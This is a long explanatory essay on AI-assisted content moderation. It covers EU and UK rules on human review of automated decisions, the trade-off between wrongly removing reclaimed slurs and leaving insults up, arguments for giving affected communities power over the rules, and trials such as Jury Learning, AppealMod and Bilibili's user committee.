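More importantly for platforms, the study tested whether models would write text, not whether they moderate it fairly. A model that refuses to write a flyer against a king may still correctly judge that someone else's flyer breaks no rule. A platform could test for fairness by taking a thousand posts that criticise leaders, swapping the names and comparing the scores. If "the president is a thief" scored 0.65 with one president's name and 0.75 with another's, a platform with a removal threshold of 0.70 would remove the post only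 when it named the second president.

The Board recommends that model makers publish how they respond to government demands, tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer, and document these risks for business customers. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the study as part of an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta. So far, none of the makers, including Meta, has to follow these recommendations.

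### What the Digital Services Act requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. It requires platforms to deal with illegal content. It leaves most other rules to the platforms, but regulates how they publish, apply and explain them. Under Article 14, platforms must describe their moderation in plain language in their terms and conditions, including their use of algorithms and human review. They must tell users about significant changes to the terms and enforce them in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, with regard for fundamental rights such as freedom of expression.

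Under Article 17, anyone whose post a platform removes or demotes is entitled to a statement of reasons. If the woman on the tram lives in the EU, the platform has to tell her which rule it thinks she broke and why, what facts it relied on, whether it used automation, and how she can challenge the decision. The list doesn't include her score or the threshold. If an engineer lowered the threshold the day before, she will probably never find out, because thresholds aren't normally part of the platform's terms.

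Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives a user whose post was removed at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Suitably qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, which the platform can't leave to software alone. This doesn't clearly require a person to read each complaint. Having a moderator approve a model's answers one by one might be enough, and a company could argue that having a supervisor check a sample is too.

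If she loses, Article 21 lets her take the dispute to any certified outside body that covers it. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the platform has to pay the body's charges if she wins. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case. The platform must engage in good faith, but the body, unlike the Oversight Board, cannot impose its decision. Small companies are exempt from the complaint and outside-dispute rules unless their platform is very large.

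Other articles concern the system as a whole. Article 15 requires yearly reports that include the automated tools' accuracy and possible rate of error. Very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. This breakdown would show if a model works badly in Estonian, but it need not include Arabic, which millions of people in the EU speak.

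Very large platforms must also assess risks to fundamental rights every year, and before they launch anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The assessment must cover their moderation systems, so a drastic change to a threshold might require a new one. They must then take reasonable measures against the risks, and Article 35 lists more resources for moderation as one option. But the Act doesn't set a minimum number of reviewers or a maximum error rate, so companies still decide their own review budgets and thresholds.

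### Complaints and penalties so far

Users have contested 165 million decisions through the complaints procedure, according to eucrim, and platforms have reversed about 30% of them, which implies some 50 million reversals. Having a person spend 30 seconds on each complaint would have taken about 1.4 million hours, or roughly 700 people working full time for a year. Five minutes each would have taken about 7,000 people. The companies could afford even that, so the number of complaints is a poor excuse for letting a model decide them with only nominal supervision.

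Outside bodies handle far fewer disputes. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe ruled about 980 times against platforms that had left up reported hate speech, and the platforms were free to ignore the rulings. Article 24 requires platforms to report what share of such rulings they carry out, which at least makes refusals visible.

The European Commission, which supervises the very large platforms, can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, in December 2025, was €120 million against X. That fine concerned X's paid blue checkmarks, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, so we can infer little from it about how the Commission would treat a platform that wrongly removes posts. In October 2025, the Commission made a more relevant preliminary finding, that Facebook's and Instagram's appeals did not let users explain themselves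 or supply evidence. The woman on the tram would have only an explanation to add in an appeal.

### How much human involvement is enough?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them to a similar degree. It allows exceptions when the person gives explicit consent, when a contract makes the decision necessary, or when the law authorises the decision with suitable safeguards.

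The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) that removing a post can affect its author significantly enough for Article 22 to apply, but doesn't always. Under the older guidance that the draft cites, the relevant effects are those on someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, or those that are prolonged or permanent. Closing the account of someone who earns a living through it would surely count, while deleting a comment with three views probably wouldn't. Most cases fall between these two, and the draft sets no clear threshold for them.

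Where Article 22 does apply, whether a platform may delete a post automatically seems to depend on how it found the post. The EDPB accepts that the DSA's procedure for reports of illegal content authorises automated decisions. If the platform finds the post through its own search, it has to check whether any exception covers the removal. The conditions are stricter still for sensitive data such as ethnic origin, political opinions and sexual orientation. The tram post probably reveals the woman's ethnic origin, and posts that reclaim slurs often reveal sensitive data about their authors.

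A platform can avoid Article 22 by involving a person, but only if the involvement is real. The older guidance excludes a "token gesture" and requires someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's highest court went further in 2023, in a case about a German agency that calculated credit scores for lenders. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The EDPB applies this to moderation, so a removal still counts as solely automated if the reviewer draws strongly on the software's recommendation.

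Nobody has settled how strongly a model's recommendations may influence the people reviewing them. Suppose a model recommends 1,000 removals, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each overturn 50. The first finds exactly the 50 mistakes. The second is in a hurry, picks 50 almost at random, and corrects only two or three mistakes. Both agree with the model 95% of the time, but only the first is really reviewing its decisions. A platform or regulator could tell them apart by secretly planting wrong recommendations and counting how many each reviewer corrects. If a team let most of them through, it would be hard to call its review meaningful human involvement, however many people it employed.

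How the DSA and the GDPR fit together is also unsettled. A company might meet the DSA's standard of "supervision" for complaints with reviewers who rely so heavily on a model that the GDPR still treats the decisions as automated. EDRi (2025), a network of digital-rights groups, asked the EDPB to stress that complying with the DSA does not by itself make the use of personal data lawful. In their own response, Keller and Husovec (2025) warned that the draft guidelines could be read in a way that would have major implications for how the two laws fit together. The consultation closed on 31 October 2025, according to the EDPB. Final guidelines would not bind the courts, but national regulators would probably follow them.

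Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened this rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally leave a significant decision to software if it tells the person, lets them contest the decision and provides human intervention on request. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that rely on sensitive data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", so the two reviewers would raise the same question under British law as under EU law. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to run an easy-to-use complaints procedure but, unlike the DSA, doesn't expressly forbid them to let software alone decide complaints.

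### Recommendations that bind nobody

In October 2026, the Oversight Board published *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, in which it announces research and asks the public to comment on how platforms should route cases to people, prevent bias, handle appeals and audit their systems. The page contains no principles yet, although its title includes "Key Principles for the Tech Industry". The research should be better informed than most outside work, because Meta has given the Board early access to its new system. That access is confidential, so outsiders may not be able to check what the Board concludes from it.

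The Board's existing statements indicate what the principles might contain. In March, Aswad and colleagues worried that language models without human rights at their core would effectively decide what people may say. They called for regular audits of actual performance and independent oversight of both human and automated moderation. Other groups are trying to influence the principles. CyberWell (2026), which monitors antisemitism online, raised in its comment the inconsistent enforcement against popular accounts that repeatedly spread hateful content.

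The EFF's July 2026 recommendations are more specific. York and McSherry want automation to help moderators, not replace them. Meta's target of automating over 90% of some reviews contradicts this. They also ask companies to disclose when they use automation, audit it for bias (especially in languages with little training data and in conflict zones), publish assessments of its effect on human rights, and check that outside suppliers meet the same standards. To follow the last recommendation, a platform would have to run something like the test with swapped names before buying a model.

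They also build on the Santa Clara Principles, moderation standards that civil society groups drew up and revised after an international consultation. Under the first principle, companies should automate removals only with "sufficiently high confidence" in the quality and accuracy of the process. York and McSherry cite leaked documents according to which Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. This presumably means that 77% of the deletions were mistakes, which is clearly too many to meet that standard. The principle is much less help in choosing between 90% and 99% accuracy, and the company still makes that choice.

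On the role of people, the EFF asks for more than any of the laws.

| Text | What people must do | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| DSA, Article 20 | supervise decisions on complaints | online platforms in the EU, apart from most small companies |
| GDPR, Article 22 | have a real influence on significant decisions, unless an exception applies | organisations that handle personal data under EU law |
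| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | intervene in significant automated decisions when the person asks | organisations that handle personal data under UK law |
| EDPB draft guidelines | be able to change the decision, and not draw strongly on the software | nobody |
| EFF recommendations | decide every appeal, promptly and after hearing the user's context | nobody |

Having a person decide every appeal would protect the woman on the tram better than human supervision would, as long as the reviewer didn't simply copy the model. Other users might get more wrong decisions if Meta is right that its models make fewer mistakes than reviewers. But that risk is more acceptable on appeal, because the reviewer has an explanation that wasn't available for the first decision.

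The EFF's last two recommendations are that lawmakers should not require automated moderation, even indirectly, and should not dictate a platform's design in order to favour or suppress particular speech. A law with very short deadlines for removals could indirectly require automation, since only software could meet them. The second recommendation guards against a real danger, as the laws of the five restrictive countries in the Board's study show, but it also leaves more decisions to companies. York and McSherry want the design of moderation to respond to the communities it affects most, yet a company could follow all eight recommendations and still decide alone what counts as a slur.

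## Why should the people affected have a say, and what speaks against it?

The argument for making companies share that decision has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Anyone who trains or runs a moderation model has to trade errors that hurt some people against errors that hurt others.
2. Technical skill doesn't settle which trade is right.
3. The people who bear the errors know things that the designers don't.
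4. Rules that a company imposes without those people lack legitimacy, meaning that people who disagree with the rules have no good reason to accept them.
5. So the people affected should share decision power.

The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the four premises. The third would only justify asking people for information, and even if all four are true, sharing power might work so badly that it isn't worth it. Most of the objections are about this gap between the premises and the conclusion.

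### A reclaimed slur

In September 2025, an Instagram user in Brazil posted nine images about older lesbian couples whom others had described as close friends. Two of the images contained "sapatão", a word for lesbians that Meta lists as a slur. According to the Oversight Board, Meta removed a different image, which didn't contain the word, and restored it only after the Board asked. The user had explained that lesbians like her use the word with pride to strip it of its negative meaning. Meta's rules allow this if the intention is clear.

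Suppose 1,000 posts contain the word. Lesbians are reclaiming it in 700 of them, and somebody is using it as an insult in the other 300. Meta could remove all the posts automatically, remove only those that score above some threshold, send them all to reviewers, or allow them all. In this invented example, reviewers get 10% of each kind wrong. The last three columns show the total harm under different views of which error is worse.

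| Policy | Reclaimed posts removed | Insults left up | Harm if both errors count 1 | Harm if a missed insult counts 5 | Harm if a wrongful removal counts 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove all | 700 | 0 | 700 | 700 | 3,500 |
| Remove at 0.50 and above | 280 | 30 | 310 | 430 | 1,430 |
| Remove at 0.90 and above | 35 | 180 | 215 | 935 | 355 |
| Allow all | 0 | 300 | 300 | 1,500 | 300 |
| Escalate all | 70 | 30 | 100 | 220 | 380 |

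If Meta doesn't have the capacity for 1,000 human reviews, the best policy is a threshold of 0.90 when a missed insult and a wrongful removal are equally bad, and 0.50 when a missed insult is five times as bad. If a wrongful removal is five times as bad, Meta should allow everything, which then does less harm than even human review.

A better model would reduce both errors at once, which is a good reason to build one and a possible objection to the first premise. But the trade-off between the errors remains as long as the model makes mistakes. *Policy Over Purpose* tested ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, with a line added to its policy to exempt reclaimed language. The average probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but it also fell by 0.06 for derogatory ones. The exception therefore protects some reclaimed posts but also causes the model to miss some abuse.

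### What an engineer can settle

An engineer can measure the two columns of errors, tell Meta how many reviews each policy needs, and work out what a policy implies. For example, removing every post is better than a threshold of 0.50 only if a missed insult is more than 14 times as bad as a wrongful removal. Some policies may look indefensible after this calculation, so technical skill narrows the choice a lot.

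No measurement of the model can show Meta whether a missed insult is 14 times as bad, five times as bad or half as bad. Two engineers could agree on every number in the error columns and still disagree about this.

As with Pinterest's reference set, the error columns depend on whose labels count as correct. *Policy Over Purpose* scored eight systems against the majority view of people from the communities concerned. For three English slurs combined, kappa was between −0.10 and 0.30, so the best system agreed with the communities only modestly more than chance. The systems, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are old, and current ones may do better.

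People outside Meta can't see its accuracy measurements. In September 2024, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta publish accuracy audits of its hate speech enforcement that allow comparison between languages. Meta offered to share global data with the Board in confidence but later postponed the assessment. The Board had received nothing by the time it decided the Brazilian case.

### Whose claims conflict?

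The woman who posted the nine images wants to use a word that belongs to her history, while a woman who gets the same word from a stranger wants it removed before her colleagues see it. They might be the same woman in different weeks, so the first premise is slightly misleading when it contrasts some people with others. Lesbians in Brazil suffer much of the harm both when moderation removes legitimate uses of the word and when it leaves abuse up. This strengthens their claim to a say, just as a patient has a strong claim to choose between two treatments with different side effects.

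The rules also affect bystanders who see the posts. The Oversight Board accepts that people who come across a slur without clear context may feel intimidated and post less, though it adds that ignoring the exceptions to the ban on slurs hurts minorities in particular. Some lesbians hate the slur used against them and would rather not see it even in a post that uses it with pride. Wagner, Kübler and colleagues warn in *Reimagining content moderation and safeguarding fundamental rights* that only the loudest are heard in communities without any moderation.

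If Meta escalated all 1,000 posts, moderators would have to read them. Moderators have an interest in seeing fewer and milder cases, which conflicts with the interest of everyone who wants a person to review the posts.

Meta wrongly leaves up some hateful posts, as well as wrongly removing posts that use reclaimed slurs. It left up posts that attacked Black people with monkey emojis until the Board overturned its decisions in February 2026, as CyberWell (2026) reported. It also left up an image of a Jewish man laughing with the devil, according to Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026). A body that represented only people whose posts Meta had removed would probably pay too little attention to such cases.

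### What the people affected know

Outsiders often miss who is speaking and how a community uses a word. For *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024) took tweets by non-binary users, swapped in various slurs, and asked six transgender and non-binary people whether the results were harmful. The annotators judged 15.5% harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur targets and 82.4% harmful if not. The researchers' criteria partly explain the gap, because most of them applied only to authors outside the group. Still, a model given only the text cannot distinguish between the two cases.

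People who work in moderation also know things that designers never hear about. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) reports on six online workshops that Lindsay Blackwell, a researcher who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, held in June and July 2022. The 33 participants were professionals from technology companies, universities and non-profits, and nine had been moderators. Blackwell asked them to list what prevents good moderation, map how it works now, and plan how to improve it.

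One participant had brought together groups from several Middle Eastern countries to compile lists of homophobic and transphobic terms for Facebook, without pay, "but then we never see them applied". The same person said moderators notice new trends before anyone else but don't feel they have a voice. Another said engineers and a product manager typically build moderators' tools with very little input from moderators. When staff visit a contractor to ask for input, the moderators seem afraid to speak freely in front of their managers. A former manager at TikTok and Facebook said communication only goes from the top down.

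Executives' friends had better access to the process. Two participants who drew a map of it listed "random issues encountered by friends of the C-suite" among the inputs that get priority.

The workshops are good evidence that professionals feel ignored, but weaker evidence about affected people in general. Blackwell recruited partly from existing contacts, and the participants were mostly Western, white and highly educated. Low-paid contract moderators were largely absent. The workshops also took place before platforms began handing policies to large language models, a change that may have made the problem worse. Neumann and colleagues argue that communities work out what their rules mean as they apply them, so they can lose influence when a model applies the rules instead.

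A more serious difficulty with the third premise is that affected people often disagree with one another. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 members of the communities that three slurs target to judge 100 posts per slur. One question was whether a moderation model should report the post as hate speech if its author belonged to the community. Their answers had a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three slurs, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

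In interviews, the researchers found that some of the disagreement came from the annotators' own experiences. One trans interviewee did not use the f-word because it seemed to belong to gay men who aren't trans. The researchers recruited the 21 annotators through groups for people in AI, and they were too few to represent any wider group. But if 21 people with similar jobs disagree this much, a larger and more varied group is unlikely to agree.

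So Meta can't find the right rule for "sapatão" by hiring a few lesbian annotators and taking the majority label. This weakens the third premise, since there may be no single answer for the community to know. But it also strengthens the second premise, because people who disagree about what the rule should be need a fair way to settle it, and labels alone don't provide one.

Some researchers have tried to avoid the problem by having software guess who is speaking. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, trained a model to predict whether the writer of a text was LGBTQ+ and used its output to detect reclaimed slurs in Italian and Spanish. Their system did about as well as an ordinary model. Chance and colleagues oppose all such predictions because the predictions support surveillance, and a list of probable lesbians would be dangerous in many countries.

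### Legitimacy, and how users used to govern

The fourth premise has some precedent. *From Community Governance to Customer Service and Back Again* (Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci, 2023) describes online communities of the 1980s and early 1990s whose members made many of the rules. On Usenet, a network of discussion groups, anyone could propose a new group. The proposal went to a vote after at least three weeks of discussion, and it passed if two thirds were in favour and "yes" had at least 100 more votes than "no".

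LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world, went further. In early 1993 its founder announced that the administrators would no longer settle disputes between users. That March, a user ran a program that made other people's characters appear to take part in violent sexual acts. After a long debate among users, an administrator deleted the user's account. The community then built a system of petitions and mediation, and by 1996 its members had approved 44 petitions that changed how LambdaMOO worked.

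Dial-up bulletin boards run from people's homes resembled benevolent dictatorships. But their operators often relied on users for money, and an unhappy user could dial another board in the same area code.

Commercial websites replaced all this with what Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci call the "customer service" model, in which professionals decide and users can complain. Zuckerman helped bring this about by writing the rules for the early web host Tripod in 1995. He and Rajendra-Nicolucci suggest several causes: sites were gaining thousands of users a day, investors wanted small teams to run them, companies feared being sued, and users no longer had a common background.

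This history shows that the present arrangement was a choice, but it is much weaker evidence that the old one would work today. LambdaMOO had a few hundred regulars, most of them connected to universities, and even Usenet's administrators ended up blocking spammers on their own authority. Zuckerman and Rajendra-Nicolucci answer that a similar arrangement works on Wikipedia at a large scale.

They also cite a survey of suspended Facebook and Twitter users by the legal scholars Tracey Meares and Tom Tyler. Users who thought the process had been fair were less likely to break the rules again. This may be partly because people who intend to carry on are quicker to call a suspension unfair. A process can also seem fair without giving anyone a vote, if the company explains its decision and listens to the appeal. One of Blackwell's participants, a product manager at Meta, thought people needn't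 agree with every decision but "have to respect the process". A company could take that as a reason to improve its appeals while keeping control of the rules.

If Meta's rule had contained no exception for reclaimed words, the woman in Brazil would have lost her post even after a fair appeal, under a rule she had no part in making. Users of the old bulletin boards could at least leave, but she would lose her followers if she did. This is the best reason to think that legitimacy requires giving users some power over the rules.

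### From being consulted to owning the system

"Having a say" can mean very different things.

| Degree | What lesbians in Brazil could do about "sapatão" | Who settles the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Being consulted | explain how they use the word | Meta |
| Supplying labels | mark example posts as reclaimed or abusive | Meta, which picks the annotators and decides how to combine their labels |
| Voting | choose between removal, escalation and allowing the word | the voters, if the result binds Meta |
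| Holding a veto | block a change, such as automatic removal | Meta and the veto holders, who have to agree |
| Owning the system | write the rule, choose the model and set the review budget | the owners, within the law |

Meta already consults a network of over 400 organisations in 113 countries, which Blackwell's unpaid participant described working for. By contrast, fans founded Archive of Our Own, a non-profit fan fiction site, so that they would own the servers. It serves more than 5 million people.

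Consultation and labelling both draw on what people know, but neither gives them the power to decide. A veto is powerful but one-sided. If lesbians could only block removals, the veto would protect women who reclaim a slur but not women who are insulted with it. A vote on the wording of a rule can also achieve little if the company can still undo an exception by lowering the threshold for removal.

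The argument supports giving affected people a share of power over the rules and over how much each kind of error should count. It supports letting them decide their own cases much less, since nobody should judge a dispute with their own harasser. It also doesn't show that only affected people could make these decisions. Elected lawmakers could settle questions of value too, but they can be worse than companies when the speech is about them. A former Twitter executive told Blackwell that governments had falsely denied that protests were happening in order to get posts removed.

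### Objections

**Majorities can silence minorities.** Lesbians are a small share of Brazilian users, so a vote of all users would let everyone else decide what lesbians may call themselves. The Global Network Initiative's *Exploring Human Rights Due Diligence in Community Moderation Models* (2025) warns that community moderation can reflect dominant norms and silence minority voices. Restricting the vote to lesbians would not solve this, because they disagree too and some of them would still be outvoted.

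The reply is that company staff already impose dominant norms. Several of Blackwell's participants complained that policies favour white, straight and Western views. A platform can also exempt some protections from any vote, as constitutions do, and these could include the right to use a slur about oneself. I think such protections answer the objection only if someone independent can enforce them.

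**Organised groups can decide the result of a vote.** Suppose a million people can vote, 1% do, and the result is 5,500 to 4,500. A campaign that brought in 1,001 more voters for the losing side would reverse it. Fake accounts make this easier, and harassers have more time to spend on it than most people.

Random selection is a good defence against capture. If the platform draws 100 people from the million, a campaign with 1,001 supporters has only about a one in ten chance of getting even one of them chosen. But nobody has a list of lesbians in Brazil to draw from, and nobody should make one. The platform would have to rely on volunteers or on organisations that claim to speak for these women, which brings back some of the risk. Capture also happens under the present system, where executives' friends have influence. A former Facebook employee described foreign governments asking the company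 to remove critics as "fake accounts".

**Participation is hard to organize and unrepresentative.** Few people want to spend time on slur policy, and those who do aren't typical. Of the 54 people who signed up for the study by Chance and colleagues, 21 finished the task, even with a $45 gift card on offer. Meta would also need separate groups for many words. According to the Oversight Board case, the five posts Meta restored in June 2026 alone included Greek and Turkish slurs against gay men and "chamar", a caste slur in India.

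Paying people helps with both problems, because it brings in those who can't afford to volunteer. Paying 100 people $200 a day for three days to discuss one word would cost $60,000, and doing so for 100 words a year would cost $6 million. Meta can afford that, and it could start where disputes are most common. In the Reddit communities that *The Gray Area* studied, bots took 44% of all moderation actions but produced 87% of the contested cases, so a log of disputes would show which automated rules to discuss first. Small platforms couldn't afford such panels, but they can more easily ask their members directly.

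**Rules must be consistent and lawful.** If every community sets its own rules, the same word may be fine in one place and forbidden in another, and users won't know what is allowed. One of Blackwell's participants mentioned a word for women that is unacceptable in the United States and normal in Australia. Some groups would also vote to allow terrible things. Another participant asked whether a platform should listen to users who see nothing wrong with child sexual abuse material.

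A vote on moderation rules should not override the law, which limits voters just as it limits companies, and no serious proposal says otherwise. The objection that voting would make moderation less consistent is weaker, because treating an insult and a reclaimed word alike is also inconsistent in a sense that matters. Companies don't offer much consistency now either. *Policy Over Purpose* found such large differences between systems that whether a post with a reclaimed word stays up may depend on which supplier the platform uses.

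**Some material can't be shown to the public.** People can't responsibly vote on images of child abuse, private messages or the details of a terrorist plot. Companies also say that if they reveal how detection works, people will evade it.

The objection holds for such material, and professionals should keep deciding individual cases. It hardly applies to "sapatão", since people in Brazil can discuss the word without seeing anybody's private messages. For cases in between, a small group bound by confidentiality could see examples, as juries do. The group could also choose between error rates without learning how to evade the model.

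**Companies can use consultation to justify decisions they have already made.** A company can hold a workshop, do what it had planned and then announce that it listened. The people who took part are worse off than if they had stayed at home, because the company can now use their names to support a rule they opposed. Even real participation may mainly benefit the platform's owner. When a participant compared moderating to picking up litter in a community garden, another replied that it would be odd if Monsanto came in and sold the vegetables.

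This objection is right about consultation, but it is a reason to give people more power. The company can commit in advance to follow the result, ask people before it has chosen an answer, and publish what it did with their advice. It can still break that commitment. LambdaMOO's users governed by petition, but its administrators, called wizards, controlled the code and the database throughout.

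## What has happened when affected people were given a share of the power?

Most trials have given affected people control over one step of moderation and left the rest to a company or research team. People have decided when a model may act alone, whose labels it should follow, which appeals succeed, or what the rules should say. Judging such a trial requires knowing how accurate the decisions were, whether people thought them fair, and how much work they took. Most trials measured only one or two of these, and improving one can worsen another.

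### Deciding when to trust the model

A community can decide in advance where a model may act alone. Lai, Carton and colleagues tested this approach in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), with 240 online workers in the United States. Half worked with Wikipedia comments and half with Reddit comments. Most could search for a word, read the comments that contained it and see which ones the model rated as toxic. Each then chose at least ten words. The model could report a comment only if it contained one of those words and the model rated it toxic. A quarter of the participants worked without the model and wrote keyword rules like AutoModerator's, which report every comment that contains the word.

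On Wikipedia, "you" turned out to be one of the most useful words for choosing which comments to trust a model with. Suppose 1,000 comments contain the word and 100 of those are personal attacks. A keyword rule would report all 1,000, and only 10% of the reports would be right. If the model flags 100 of the 1,000 and 80 of those are attacks, 80% of the reports are right. The word works very badly as a keyword rule, but it is useful for selecting comments for a model that can distinguish attacks from ordinary replies.

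On the Wikipedia comments, people and the model together were more precise than the model alone or the keyword rules. On Reddit, they were more precise than the model alone but no better than the keyword rules. The model was trained on Wikipedia, and on Reddit only 58% of its flags were correct, even at a threshold of 0.93. It wrongly flagged a Pakistani gamer's complaint about a ban for typing a slur for Pakistanis.

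Participants were about as confident in their rules on Reddit as on Wikipedia, so they don't seem to have noticed how much worse the model was on Reddit. Some also saw a list of the words the model relied on most. The list helped them write rules faster, but on Reddit their rules were less precise than plain keyword rules. Lai and colleagues suspect people took words from the list without checking how well the model handled them.

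The work took about ten minutes, and participants found it moderately demanding with or without the model. The researchers didn't ask whether the results seemed fair. They also didn't measure what share of all toxic comments the rules caught, and a list of ten well-chosen words could be very precise but still miss most of them.

The researchers kept most of the important choices. They picked the model, the labels that defined toxicity, and a bonus in which one false report cancelled out one correct report. They didn't tell participants how accurate the model was. The participants were paid workers, not moderators or targets of abuse. The researchers mention real moderators only in an anecdote. They once ran a version of the model on a Reddit community, and the moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms.

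The precision figures are out of date because the model was a version of BERT, but the idea is still useful. For example, a community could let a current model act alone on spam and require a person to review any post that contains a slur.

Wikipedia's volunteers have more control than Lai's participants did, because each language edition can decide whether software may undo suspected vandalism automatically and how cautious it should be. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Learning to defer a decision-making to moderators*, a proposal on the public task list for Wikipedia's software, would also have tools hand over decisions the model can't make reliably. The main motive is workload, as volunteers who investigate suspicious accounts with a tool called CheckUser reported long sessions and fatigue, and one got a headache every time. The task is still open, so there are no results, and the proposal leaves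 open who would define "reliably". An overly cautious threshold would send even more cases to people who are already tired.

### Choosing whose judgement the model follows

An ordinary classifier learns the majority label, so annotators from a small group rarely affect what it does. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) built a model that predicts how each individual annotator would rate a new comment. A moderator can then specify a jury, such as six men and six women with equal numbers of White, Hispanic, Asian and Black jurors. The software draws annotators who fit the description and combines their predicted ratings. It repeats the draw many times so that the verdict doesn't depend on a single draw.

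The choice of jurors can decide the case. Suppose 20% of lesbian annotators and 60% of the others would remove a post that contains "sapatão". A jury of 12 with one lesbian member would cast 0.2 + 11 × 0.6 = 6.8 votes for removal on average, so the post would come down. With four lesbian members, the average is 0.8 + 8 × 0.6 = 5.6, and the post would stay up. The software can search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict, so a moderator could learn that replacing three jurors would have kept the post up.

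When 18 moderators of online communities composed juries for judging toxicity, their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people found in the original dataset. This changed the verdict on 14% of comments. The change can't be counted as an improvement in accuracy, because the juries being compared disagree about the right answer. But the system represented its jurors much better than an ordinary model did, with an average error of 0.62 points in predicting an individual juror's rating, compared with 1.05.

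Gordon and colleagues also cite an analysis of how much disagreement the usual tests leave out. A toxicity classifier's AUC fell from 0.95 against majority labels to 0.73 when the test also counted the labels of people outside the majority.

Software predicted these jurors' votes from comments they had once labelled. The jurors themselves never voted, and they couldn't hear an argument or refuse to take part. Moderators could choose a jury's makeup, but only from the people and categories in a dataset somebody else had collected, so they couldn't seat a Brazilian lesbian if the dataset didn't include any. The method's great advantage over real juries is that composing a jury takes little work, because one jury can judge any number of posts.

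Like conditional delegation, the system depends on a generation of models that platforms have since replaced. A platform that uses a current language model typically gives it a written policy instead of a jury, and the model applies one reading of that policy. The question of whose reading it is remains, but nobody has to answer it by choosing jurors any more.

### Filtering ban appeals on Reddit

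Reddit's volunteer moderators already decide cases, so giving them more power mainly means giving them better tools. They banned over 4.9 million users from their communities in 2021. Anyone with a permanent ban can appeal with a single sentence, and the moderators then look through the user's history and ask questions, sometimes getting abuse in reply.

*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that researchers and moderators designed together for this problem. The moderators came mainly from r/pics, a picture-sharing community with 29 million members. A bot answers each appeal with a form that asks what the user did and why, which rule led to the ban, and what they would do differently. The form also shows five comments and asks which ones the community should allow. The bot hides the appeal from moderators until the user completes the form, and then a moderator reads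 everything and decides.

For four months in 2022, the researchers randomly sent people who appealed their bans through either AppealMod or the usual process. About 70% of those who got AppealMod's form gave up. Moderators therefore saw only 30% of these appeals, yet they granted roughly as many as in the other group. If each process received 100 appeals and moderators granted 10, they would read ten appeals for every ban lifted without the form and three with it.

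This is the clearest reduction in workload in any of the trials. It also spared moderators a lot of abuse, because users abandoned 91% of the appeals that a toxicity model flagged. But some of those users may have been sincere. The researchers warn that the model, Google's Perspective, misjudges people who quote what they said before the ban. The woman on the tram would probably have had to quote the slur to explain her post, so the model might have flagged her appeal too.

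The evidence on accuracy is weaker. None of the users whose appeals succeeded got a second ban during the experiment, which suggests that moderators weren't letting the wrong people back in. But even with equal numbers of successful appeals, different kinds of people may have succeeded, because the form might have put off some people with good cases while helping others explain themselves. In a pilot, 11 of the 34 people who completed the form said they didn't know why they had been banned, so the team made users copy the reason from the ban message.

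None of the trial's planned measures covered whether banned users thought the process was fair. The users didn't know they were in an experiment. The moderators wanted to see natural behaviour, so they gave consent on the users' behalf, and a university ethics board approved this. Moderators had a real part in designing AppealMod, but the extra work fell on banned users, who had no part in the design.

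The moderators insisted on keeping every final decision for themselves. One worried that a bot would reject somebody who sincerely asked what was wrong with a slur. Another said that talking to a banned user sometimes showed that the moderator "simply did not get the joke".

### Three hundred votes on one comment

Bilibili, a Chinese video site with over 300 million active users, lets some of its users settle cases by vote. Viewers write comments that scroll across the video, full of slang and in-jokes that software often misreads. Employees who know the culture can do better, but there are so many comments that checking them by hand is difficult and expensive. In 2017 the company set up a Disciplinary Committee of users to judge some of the comments. Shang (2025) joined the committee for eight months between 2020 and 2023, judged 242 cases, and describes it in *Shifting platform governance*.

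Users can apply if they are active on the site, have no record of violations and have verified their real names. Membership lasts a month. To stay on, a member has to be active on at least ten days and judge at least 50 cases. Members can watch the video, read the guidelines and see what other members think before they vote. About 300 people vote on each case, and the majority wins. Active members get a badge and virtual coins.

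Requiring a clean record is reasonable, but it also excludes anyone the platform has wrongly punished. Members also often don't know the subject. On average, only 26% of the members on a case usually watched that kind of video, which weakens the argument for relying on users to understand the jokes.

Shang doesn't measure accuracy, so we can't tell whether 300 users decide better than one trained employee. Members who see other people's opinions before voting may copy them, and then 300 votes contain much less information than they seem to. The Venire panels on Reddit avoided this by hiding the votes until everyone had voted.

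The system also takes a lot of work. If each vote takes 20 seconds, the committee spends 100 minutes on a single comment. A member who judges the minimum of 50 cases a month casts only a sixth as many votes as one case needs. Users post nearly 2 billion of these comments a year. If one in a thousand went to the committee, Bilibili would need about a million members judging 50 cases a month.

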